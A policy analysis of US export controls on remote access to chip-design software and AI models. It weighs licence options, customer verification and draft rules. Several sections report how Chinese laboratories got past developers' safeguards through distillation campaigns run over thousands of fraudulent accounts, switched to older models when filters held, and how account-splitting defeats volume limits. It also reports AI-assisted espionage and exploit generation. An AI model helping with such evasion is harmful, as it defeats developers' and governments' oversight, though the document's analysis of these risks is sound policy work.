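This argument is much weaker for 3D006. The United States does not want an unlicensed Chinese company to have these tools, and a company that uses them under observation can still finish its chip. The vendor might learn something by watching, but it may not understand what the chip is for, and it has no general duty to report an ordinary design to the government. The alternatives are also worse for the customer. Older copies may not support gate-all-around designs, and pirated ones are hard to keep compatible with the factory's design kit. A ban on hosted use would probably push some companies towards these alternatives, but they would work more slowly.

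Hosting also helps only if vendors pay attention. An industry expert told Richardson and Aarne that determined customers could use false identity documents, disguise their location or set up intermediary companies. Vendors have a financial reason to overlook signs of such evasion. Better information would not have prevented Cadence's sales to a Chinese military university, though the penalties recorded in Cadence's *Commitments and Contingencies* give vendors a reason to be more careful.

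### Three possible policies

BIS could add no controls on remote use of chip-design software, require a licence for remote use of 3D006 tools only, or require one for remote use of all design software. The table assumes that the rules on downloads stay as they are.

| Policy | What it would stop | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control on logins | Nothing beyond present rules | Hosted use of 3D006 tools | A way around the download control stays open |
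| Control of 3D006 tools | Unlicensed hosted design of gate-all-around chips | Other advanced designs and copies obtained elsewhere | User checks on a small group of customers |
| Control of all design software | Most hosted design by Chinese companies | The same 3D991 tools when downloaded | Customers move to installed copies or Chinese suppliers |

Leaving remote logins uncontrolled would avoid new compliance work, and would be reasonable if few restricted companies use hosted tools. BIS could still act against downloads, controlled files and known prohibited uses. But demand for hosted 3D006 tools could grow as more factories adopt gate-all-around transistors and vendors add AI services that customers probably have to reach over a network. BIS could easily reduce this uncertainty by asking the three vendors how many customers in China use hosted tools, and which ones.

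Controlling logins to 3D006 software has the best balance of benefits and costs. Vendors already need a licence to send these tools to China, so they would lose few lawful sales there beyond any hosted access they now sell. Richardson and Aarne expect checks on gate-all-around users to be a small burden because there are so few such users. The benefit would also be small, since companies could still use intermediaries, and BIS can already stop some of the finished chips at the factory. The control would work better if allied governments adopted it too. They agreed to control downloads of these tools, but a vendor in a country that did not control logins could still offer remote access.

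There is a good case for also controlling logins to the 3D992 packaging tools, which Chinese companies already need a licence to download. These tools may matter more to China in the near term, because Chinese companies can combine several less advanced chips to make up for the advanced ones they cannot buy or manufacture. If BIS controlled logins only to 3D006, it would leave open the more practical route to a powerful processor.

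A control on remote use of all design software makes little sense while downloads of software classified under 3D991 need no licence, because customers could install the same programs instead. BIS could prevent this by restricting downloads too, as it did in 2025. That would put the vendors' entire Chinese revenue at risk and give Chinese suppliers their best opportunity yet. It would also slow many Chinese designers in the short term, so a government that expected a military crisis within a few years might accept these drawbacks. For a longer competition, they make it a poor choice.

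## What controlling remote use of AI models would gain and cost

A licence requirement for using American AI models over a network could be meant to prevent three harms. Someone might use a model to break into a network or develop a weapon. A rival laboratory might train its own model on an American model's answers, a practice called distillation. A model might also help a rival country's companies, armed forces and AI researchers do their ordinary work better. Distillation by Chinese laboratories is the best documented of these harms, but those laboratories already use false accounts to get access, so a licence requirement alone would not stop them. A requirement could do more to limit help with ordinary work, although Chinese models offer much of the same help a few months later.

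### Hacking, spying and weapons

Much of the public evidence of direct misuse comes from Anthropic's reports on Claude, the family of models that includes Fable and Mythos. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group's operation, which Anthropic detected in September 2025. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, surveillance, biological misuse and conventional weapons development.

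One of these cases was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. In another, Chinese undergraduates produced exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a religious affairs intelligence office in China replaced many teams of analysts with a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers from mobile operators' data. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they show what is possible but not how common such uses are.

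A licence requirement would have had little direct effect on the Chinese cases. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so these users had already got past one ban. A spy agency also would not apply for a licence in its own name. The requirement might still help by giving developers a legal reason to check their customers more carefully.

The Senate's Remote Access Security Act would not cover the consultant in the Malian case, because Mali is not one of the bill's four countries. The House bill could, but BIS may not need either bill. ECRA already lets the government restrict what US persons do for foreign security and intelligence services, even when no item is exported or transferred. A rule based on that power could cover a government's surveillance work without affecting every other customer in Mali.

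Attackers can also download models instead of using them remotely, and nobody can revoke access to a downloaded copy. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with published weights. The model turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit.

Better filters may be more useful than a licence requirement. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable 5 reached the public only in June and was offline for part of the period the report covers.

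### Training a rival model on the answers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

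The later numbers are much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, peaking at almost three million a day. Anthropic attributed another 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in June and July. The total is about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total, although the periods differ.

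Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation. It competes with these laboratories, and in July it cited distillation when urging tighter export controls, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). But US agencies support the general accusation. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Moonshot has denied building its Kimi K3 model this way.

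It is harder to establish how much the Chinese laboratories gained. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, quotes a US official as saying that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, similarly concluded that distillation from Claude was part of the explanation for that model but nowhere near all of it.

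In October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extract by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The next month, Z.ai missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). If that is right, distillation mattered a good deal to at least one Chinese company, and a developer's own defences slowed that company before any licence requirement existed.

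Some distillation can continue even if those defences fail only partly. In one project that Reuters reviewed, Shanghai researchers improved an Alibaba model using about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model. Even at one hundredth of its peak rate, Alibaba would have collected about 30,000 answers a day. A small set of answers can be enough to teach a model a narrow skill, but copying a leading model's broader abilities takes far more.

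### Would a licence stop distillation?

A licence requirement would not deter Alibaba, which according to Anthropic was already using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It would mainly affect American companies. At present, a developer that ignores distillation breaks no export rule, and distillers whom Anthropic blocks can move to a less careful provider. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, notes that Anthropic has therefore asked other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences. A legal duty would also cover companies that decline this request.

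Controlling remote use would also give the government a clear violation to punish. Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to Reuters, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competing models. Under the House bill, BIS could treat a Chinese laboratory's unlicensed use of a controlled model as an export violation without first showing that anyone stole intellectual property.

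But a badly designed requirement could make distillation harder to see by discouraging developers from reporting it. Anthropic voluntarily published its count of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. If serving a disguised Chinese laboratory were a violation, that count might be treated as an admission of 151 million violations. The House bill's reference to negligence is unclear and might not protect even a careful developer. Congress would do better to expressly protect developers who make reasonable checks and report what they find.

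### General help to a rival

Anthropic says that Alibaba, besides collecting Claude's answers, used Claude to build its internal training systems and advance its research on model design. This is the third kind of harm, and filters are poorly suited to preventing it because a request to speed up a training program looks much the same whether it comes from Hangzhou or Seattle. Only a restriction based on who is asking can distinguish the two requests, so the case for a licence requirement is, in principle, strongest here.

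The evidence that US AI models benefit China's military is extensive but mostly concerns older models. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers in a People's Liberation Army unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. A university with close links to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, to produce training data for monitoring social media.

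A control limited to the most advanced models would not have covered either project. The January 2025 entry for model weights, for example, applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the models in these projects were almost certainly far below that threshold. BIS could set a lower one, but it would then regulate models weaker than those anyone can download.

Nobody appears to have measured how much access to American models adds to China's economy. The benefit could be large, because a model can help with almost any office job. But most of it would go to ordinary businesses, and their use of a chatbot for invoices or customer complaints is a weak reason for an export control. A licence requirement would work best against these businesses, since a legitimate company is more likely to obey it than an army unit is.

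### How soon a Chinese model offers the same help

The value of any control depends on how soon a blocked user can find something as good elsewhere. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are the most important alternative, and many of the best are Chinese.

Several groups have estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. *How far behind are open models?* compares tests with public questions to tests with secret ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI research engineer, finds when a closed model first matched each open model's score on a fixed index.

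| Estimate | Date | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average since January |
| AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Generally 2 to 6 months at release |

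The shortest gaps probably understate how far open models lag. Developers can train a model towards questions they have seen, so private tests are likely to be a better guide to practical work. Mozilla also campaigns for open models. Still, in the newest comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which was only 64 days old when Moonshot released Kimi's weights.

Suppose BIS barred Chinese users from an American model released on 1 January. They could download an equivalent in early May if downloadable models lag by four months, or between September and November if they lag by eight to ten. If BIS barred them from every new American model, Chinese users would stay about that far behind for as long as the lag lasted.

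A delay of this length matters more for some harms than for others. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a few months give defenders time to fix many of them. The same delay would make little difference to a Chinese furniture exporter. The delay could be significant for AI research, because a laboratory that works faster now can use the results to build its next model.

The American models' lead is also wider in hacking than in overall scores. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitGym, a harder test, Kimi scored 20.7, against 34.5 for Opus 5.5 and 42.4 for GPT-6 Astra. A state hacking group that lost access to the American models would therefore lose some useful hacking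 ability, at least for a time.

Another good argument for controls is that API access gives a user both the model's answers and the use of the American chips that produce them. Someone who switches to an open model has to find chips elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving the model's predecessor. According to the same report, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the leading one.

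Most Chinese users do not need to run the model themselves, because they can send prompts to a Chinese company that does. But those companies are short of chips too, and every chip they use to serve customers is unavailable for training. Denying API access would therefore add to the pressure from the chip controls. The effect would likely be small for now, since the leading American developers already refuse most of this business.

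A control might also change the gap. If distillation has been the main reason for Chinese progress, stopping it would widen the gap and make the control more valuable. The gap would change much less if the two people who disputed the official's view are right. Computing power may matter more than either side of that dispute allows. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects to take a year or longer between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. BIS already has a rule aimed at that supply.

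### What a control would cost

A control limited to China would cost OpenAI and Anthropic little revenue, because they have already given up most of that market. Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid use while trying to stop distillation, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Tokens are the short pieces of text by which developers charge. Developers that still serve Chinese-owned companies abroad would lose more.

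A control covering all foreigners would put a much larger business at risk, because customers can switch models easily. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. Closed models nevertheless accounted for 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. Customers with demanding work were evidently willing to pay for them, but a company may stop paying for a better model if it could suddenly lose access to it.

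Foreign customers have had reason to worry about losing access to American AI since June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut down two models. In *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (The Blaze, 2026), Vidyanand Choudhary, a professor of information systems, argues that friendly countries will build alternatives if they think Washington can cut them off under broad and discretionary rules. Choudhary also expects American companies to block more customers than the law requires when they cannot tell who is allowed. A Chinese hosted service may be no safer, since Beijing is reportedly preparing to restrict foreign access to its own most advanced models. But a German manufacturer that has downloaded a model's weights does not depend on either government for access to that model.

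Driving users away would also reduce what developers can learn about misuse. Anthropic found the state-sponsored hacking group because the group was using Claude, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If both had run downloaded weights on their own machines, no American company would have seen their prompts. This is a better argument for serving ordinary foreign customers than for serving known adversaries, because a developer that identifies a hostile intelligence service should cut it off even if watching it would be informative.

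Controls would burden foreign students as well as the foreign researchers at AI companies. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that universities might need licences for their foreign students to use AI models and cloud services. It cites figures showing that 83 percent of the doctorates earned by international students in 2021 were in science and engineering. The House bill could have this effect, but the Senate bill would not, because it covers only users outside the country.

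### What developers already do

The leading developers have their own regional bans. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. Tobin reports in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that Chinese programmers mostly turned to an open model from the American company Meta, and that within a year DeepSeek and Alibaba had released strong models of their own. The ban does not explain all of that progress, since the Chinese government had been financing AI for years, but users found substitutes quickly.

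In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to organisations under majority Chinese control wherever they operate, according to the Romanian news outlet Mediafax. The Senate bill's definition of whom BIS could restrict is similar, but it is based on the location of a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. A government control on the same customers would therefore change little at Anthropic, except that the company could no longer reverse its policy for commercial reasons. It would also make Anthropic's competitors adopt a similar policy.

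Filters screen what users ask and how they ask it, so they can also stop an American criminal, whom an export control would not cover. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber capabilities, gave up when the defences proved harder to break, and moved to an older Claude model. The filter on Fable succeeded, but the switch shows that developers must protect their older models too. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its distillation filters below 0.1 percent, but a million legitimate requests could still produce up to 1,000 wrongful blocks.

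Programmes for vetted users specify who may have a sensitive capability instead of who may not. They suit cybersecurity, where defenders need to ask many of the same questions as attackers. In June 2026 Commerce used a list of trusted partners when it restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5. Vetting requires care. Anthropic had to tighten its checks on security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups after finding that people most often exploited these routes to open fraudulent accounts. Vetting also favours large, well-known organisations over, say, a small security firm in Nairobi.

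### The pre-release framework and the distillation bills

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine top AI models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Commerce directed Anthropic to restrict two models that same month. Just Security contrasts Commerce's directive with the executive order's praise for removing bureaucratic constraints on AI developers. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

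Early testing can reveal flaws in a model's safeguards, which an export licence does not address. If government testers had found the way around Fable 5's safeguards a month before launch, Anthropic might have fixed it before anyone in any country could exploit it. But the framework does not restrict who uses a model after launch, and outsiders cannot judge how well it works while its terms are secret.

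Bills aimed at distillation would penalise the laboratories that copy models rather than require developers to obtain licences. The main one is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, it would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract results from American models, and consider adding them to the Entity List or imposing sanctions under emergency economic powers. The draft also encourages a centre where companies and the government can share information about extraction campaigns. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

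This approach fits the evidence on distillation better than a general licence requirement does, because the accusations concern a few identifiable companies, and it would not affect a programmer in Canada. Putting Alibaba on the Entity List would restrict the items it can receive, but under BIS's established reading, a prompt sent to Claude would still not involve an export. Sanctions could go further and bar American companies from all dealings with Alibaba, including selling it API access, subject to the dispute over informational materials.

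The government could list these companies without a new law, but Zhou found that by mid-October it had not listed any of them for distillation. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences might make immediate government action less necessary. Relying on these defences is reasonable if companies other than Anthropic adopt them, but riskier if distillers can switch to another American model.

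### Control the weights but leave access open?

Choudhary proposes that the more lasting capability a transaction transfers, the stronger the case for requiring a license. The case is strongest for model weights, because the developer can never recall them, and weakest for ordinary use of a monitored service. BIS made the same distinction in January 2025, when it controlled weights but not API access.

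The principle is sound for most users. It also shows a gap in present law, because BIS has deleted its control on model weights and an ordinary Chinese company could probably buy them without a licence. It would be odd to require a licence for a student to ask a model questions while allowing the model itself to be sold without one.

The best reply is that access can also transfer lasting capability. A laboratory that trains a model on millions of Claude's answers still has that model after Anthropic closes its accounts. Alibaba also keeps any training systems Claude helped it build. This second benefit will grow as models do more research on their own, and a laboratory might gain more from using the best model for a year than from owning the weights of an older one. Monitoring is only a partial answer. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba, so it did not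 stop the campaign at the start.

This reply holds for rival AI laboratories, but it does not justify requiring a licence for every user. A bank in London that uses a chatbot is not building a competing model, and neither are most companies in Shanghai. Distillation also depends on the volume and pattern of queries, which developers can measure, whereas a general licence requirement would apply equally to a user who asks one question and a user who asks ten million.

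Congress could write that difference into a remote-access statute. The statute would let BIS require a licence when a developer knows, or has good reason to suspect, that it is serving an AI laboratory or a military or intelligence body from one of the four countries. Serving other users would not require one. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose few customers, and any less careful American competitor would have to turn away the same laboratories.

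## How a control on remote use could be applied and enforced

A licence requirement aimed at Chinese AI laboratories or chip designers works only if the company running the service can recognise them. Chip-design vendors and model providers usually don't meet their users in person, and the users the requirement targets have reasons to lie about who they are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer. Much of the industry's response to that proposal also applies to a control on remote use.

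### One login, from sign-up to use

Suppose an engineer at the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen chip company opens an account for a hosted 3D006 tool, the kind used to design gate-all-around chips. At sign-up, the vendor receives an email address, a payment method and a Singapore IP address. The vendor's software can check the IP address against a list of countries in a fraction of a second, but the result would be the same if the engineer were in Shenzhen and routing the connection through Singapore.

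A passport scan takes a few minutes and can show that an engineer is Chinese, but it does not show who employs the engineer, who might work for an American chip company. It also may not settle nationality for legal purposes, because a Canadian passport does not show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States.

The vendor then screens the employer. Slides from the ESD Alliance webinar recommend automated screening against the restricted-party lists before a customer joins and continually afterwards, with "fuzzy" matching to catch variant spellings. A computer does this in seconds, but a person has to investigate each possible match. The Singapore subsidiary is not on any list, so it passes.

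A provider would learn of the Shenzhen parent only by asking who owns the customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud and web-hosting companies, told Commerce that providers rarely ask this, and that the information is often secret and commercially valuable. A well-known corporate group may name its subsidiaries in an annual report, but tracing a chain of private holding companies can take weeks and still leave the owner uncertain.

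Purpose is the hardest to establish, because a customer can state one at sign-up and pursue another later. A design vendor may be able to infer something about it from the factory design kit the engineer loads, and a model provider can analyse prompts. A company that rents out bare machines sees much less of what its customers do. The coalition said its members could not tell when a customer was training an AI model.

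| Fact | Usual check | Time needed | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address, payment card | Seconds | The user connects through another country |
| Nationality | Passport, live photograph | Minutes | Stolen or forged documents |
| Employer | Company register, restricted-party lists | Seconds, or longer for a possible match | A front company |
| Ultimate parent | Ownership records, customer's declaration | Minutes to weeks | Private or layered ownership |
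| Purpose | Customer's statement, pattern of use | Not settled at sign-up | The customer lies or changes projects |

Each kind of rule requires different facts about the user. A control on all foreign persons, which the House bill would permit, depends on nationality and residence. The Senate bill depends mainly on location and the ultimate parent company. The Entity List depends on the name of the user's employer, and an end-use rule depends on what the user intends to do. Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic depended on nationality. A developer can check one person's nationality in minutes but could not check that of all its users in an afternoon.

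Ownership may soon matter for the Entity List too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended until 9 November 2026 a rule that would extend its end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed companies. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a notice extending the suspension. If BIS lets the rule take effect, companies will need to check who owns a customer as well as whether its name is on the list.

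### Resellers and shared accounts

These checks depend on the account holder being the user. If the Shenzhen company buys access from a reseller in Singapore, the American vendor may see only the reseller's name and a paid invoice. The vendor could demand the reseller's customer list, but the coalition pointed out that resellers consider these lists some of their most valuable data. A reseller that hands over its list helps a vendor that may want to sell to the same customers directly.

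Even a perfect check at sign-up can't stop users from sharing accounts. An engineer in Singapore could pass the check and then give the password to ten colleagues in Shenzhen. The vendor may notice overlapping sessions or an account in use for twenty hours a day, but only if it keeps logs and someone reads them. The law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that companies consider location screening, identity management and audit logs in case the Remote Access Security Act passes.

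AI models are often built into other companies' products, so the developer may not know who the end users are. For example, a software company in Jakarta might pay for API access and build a translation app that a million people use. The developer would see only one customer and its prompts. Requiring the Jakarta company to identify every user would be impractical, so a rule would have to specify how much the company must know about them.

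### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out the Commerce Department's plan to make providers of infrastructure as a service identify their customers. The plan rested on emergency powers and was aimed mainly at hackers who rent American servers, but providers would also have had to report foreigners training powerful AI models. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details, email, telephone number and internet addresses. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to identify anyone who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25 percent of it.

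Providers could have chosen their own methods, as long as they formed "a reasonable belief" about each foreign customer's identity. They would have had to keep verification records for two years, certify their programmes every year and require foreign resellers to run similar checks. A provider could instead have sought an exemption by showing that it had a good programme for detecting abuse. Commerce refused to exempt small companies, reasoning that attackers would use them instead.

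Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The upper figure is more than 600 times the lower, so Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover or how much they would have to change.

The coalition thought even the upper figure was far too low. It compared Commerce's $39 per check with a 2022 survey of banks, which spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a programme. The bank figures are too high for most server rentals, which don't involve the kind of account that a bank investigates for months. But 20 minutes is implausibly short for checking a company with several layers of owners.

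CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, objected more fundamentally that a provider cannot identify its foreign customers without also checking its American ones. Commerce had proposed that providers collect details from every customer but verify only the foreign ones. A dishonest foreigner would claim to be American, so a cautious provider would verify everyone. CCIA also expected conflict with European privacy law, which limits the data a company may gather, and warned that attackers could use stolen identities. It said a presidential advisory committee had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

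That last finding is less damaging to a control on design software, because the vendor has more chances to discover who its customer is. A chip designer needs the same tools for months, asks for technical support and has to pay large invoices, whereas a hacker may need a server for an afternoon and can then abandon it.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025, lists the plan as proposed but not final. Commerce does not appear to have finalised it since. The November 2026 chip rule instead requires chip suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers. For the largest users of computing power, this partly overlaps with the proposed plan.

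### A few thousand companies or hundreds of millions of people

Suppose a design vendor has 3,000 corporate customers and a model provider has 300 million users. At Commerce's figure of $39 a check, the vendor would spend $117,000 and the model provider $11.7 billion. At 20 minutes a check, the model provider would need 100 million hours, or a year's work for about 50,000 people. Automation would greatly reduce this burden, but automated checks are also the easiest for a determined user to fool.

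The vendor could afford to check its customers thoroughly. Even at $4,500 per customer, the top of the banks' range, it would spend $13.5 million, or about 0.25% of Cadence's 2025 revenue. Its sales staff also know many of its customers, and its contracts can require customers to disclose their owners.

Mistakes also grow with the number of users. A check that wrongly blocks one customer in a thousand would leave the vendor with three companies to telephone, but it would lock out 300,000 of the model provider's users, most of whom would never speak to a member of staff. A workable rule for models therefore has to leave most users unchecked and concentrate on the few whose volume of use or behaviour gives a reason to investigate.

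### Choosing what triggers the control

BIS has several ways to narrow a control, and it has tried most of them on chips or model weights. A technical threshold is the easiest to apply because the provider can test its own product without relying on customers' statements, but it goes out of date. A gate-all-around test for design tools should last some years, while a threshold based on training compute may miss a smaller model that performs just as well.

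Checking users against a list of barred names is easy to automate, but a barred company can evade it by using a new name. The January 2026 BIS policy on sales of H200 chips to China goes further by requiring applicants to name any intended remote users that are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. Applicants must therefore research users' ownership before BIS decides. That is reasonable for the roughly 100 additional applications a year that BIS expected, but it would be unworkable for every chatbot subscription.

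A volume limit spares small users the paperwork. The AI Diffusion Rule had one for chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that a customer could receive any number of shipments as long as the total stayed below a yearly limit. Such a limit is difficult to enforce because no single seller knows what the others have supplied. A user of AI models could similarly stay below the limit at each of four American developers while exceeding it in total.

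BIS can also give allies a general authorisation, so that their companies need no individual licences. The same 2025 rule had such an exception, and its list of partners included Taiwan, so BIS need not limit the authorisation to treaty allies. For remote use, the authorisation should depend on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If it depended on where the user was located, the Shenzhen company's engineers in Tokyo would qualify.

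A company from a country outside the authorisation could apply once for approval. BIS created a version of this for data centres in 2024. Approved customers could receive chips under what Export Compliance Daily described as a general authorisation in place of multiple licences. Holland & Knight report that BIS removed that scheme in November 2026, along with the exceptions for allies and small volumes. The older, general programme for approved customers remains, according to National Law Review.

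Finally, BIS could require record-keeping but not a licence. Records would not stop anyone from using a tool, but they would let BIS find out how much hosted design work Chinese companies do. Record-keeping is the sensible choice for 3D991 software, which most Chinese customers can download freely. Customers would also avoid losing access while a licence application is pending, a risk that Latham & Watkins advises companies to plan for.

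### A draft control for chip-design software

A rule for hosted design tools could have four parts:

- A provider needs a licence to give remote access to 3D006 or 3D992 software if it knows, or has reason to know, that the user works for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or is designing a chip for one.
- Other companies need no licence once the provider has verified their ownership.
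- Each engineer has a separate login, and the provider keeps access records for five years, as exporters already do for other transactions.
- A reseller makes the same checks and lets the provider audit them.

BIS would need a statute that covers software as a service before it could issue this rule. The rule is designed not to depend on the engineer's nationality, so a Chinese citizen who works for a chip company in Oregon could keep using the tools. The Singapore subsidiary in the example would need a licence because its parent company is in Shenzhen.

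This control is vulnerable to intermediaries that look legitimate. A locally owned design-services company in Singapore could pass the ownership check, open an account and lay out a chip for a hidden client in Shenzhen. Its engineers would use their own logins from their own office, so nothing suspicious would appear in the records. The words "designing a chip for one" make this unlawful, but the vendor could not easily discover it.

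BIS could reduce the problem by requiring design-services firms to name the final client and the intended factory for each project. The factory will eventually learn who is ordering the chip, and a mismatch between its customer and the name given to the vendor would be good evidence of deception. This check happens only after the design is finished, and it doesn't work if the factory is in China.

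### A draft control for AI models

A rule for models should leave ordinary users alone:

- It applies only to models that BIS has described in a published entry, by what they can do as well as how much computation went into training them.
- A developer needs a licence to serve anyone it knows, or has good reason to suspect, is an AI laboratory or a military or intelligence body from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
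- A developer need not verify a customer who sends fewer than 1,000 prompts a day, unless something else looks suspicious.
- Above that level, it verifies the customer's identity, employer and ultimate parent.
- A developer that makes these checks and promptly reports what it finds is not liable for users who deceive it.

BIS's H200 policy already includes a narrow restriction on remote use of models. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will give barred military users or listed companies remote access to "any algorithm trained on" those chips. BIS could not impose that condition on a model that an American company runs in the United States, because there would be no chip licence to attach it to.

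A laboratory could easily get around the draft's limit by splitting its work among many accounts. By Anthropic's figures, Alibaba used roughly 3,500 fraudulent accounts for 151 million exchanges. Spread evenly over three months, that is about 470 per account a day, less than half the draft's limit. With a limit of 100 a day, Alibaba would need about 16,400 accounts to collect the same number of answers in the same time, fewer than the 24,000 that Anthropic had already linked to three other laboratories in February. The lower limit would also catch many programmers whose software sends hundreds of prompts in a morning.

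The limit therefore has to apply to groups of accounts that appear to belong together because they share a payment method, an internet address or an unusual pattern of questions. Developers can find such groups better than BIS can, but they will sometimes be wrong. Students on one campus, for example, may share an internet address and ask similar questions before an exam. The rule would need a quick way to restore an account after a mistake.

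### Enforcing either rule

BIS would mostly have to enforce both rules through the provider, which has the records and would be hurt by penalties. It could inspect a design-software vendor's files on customer ownership and ask why an account showed connections from Shenzhen. This is feasible with three large vendors. There are also few AI developers, but BIS would need technical staff to judge whether a developer had missed a group of linked accounts or had chosen not to look.

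Punishing the user is harder. A company in Shenzhen may have no American assets to seize, although BIS can put it on the Entity List and cut off other supplies. If the company doesn't depend on those supplies, closing its account may be the only practical penalty.

### Europe, Britain and Japan

A US rule would be less effective if the same customer could log in to a similar tool supplied from an allied country. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation defines an export to include sending software abroad electronically and "making available in an electronic form" such software to people outside the EU. The second phrase is broader than the American "shipment or transmission". It could cover giving foreigners access to a hosted program, or only posting a copy for them to download. The regulation does not specify which, and national authorities decide individual cases.

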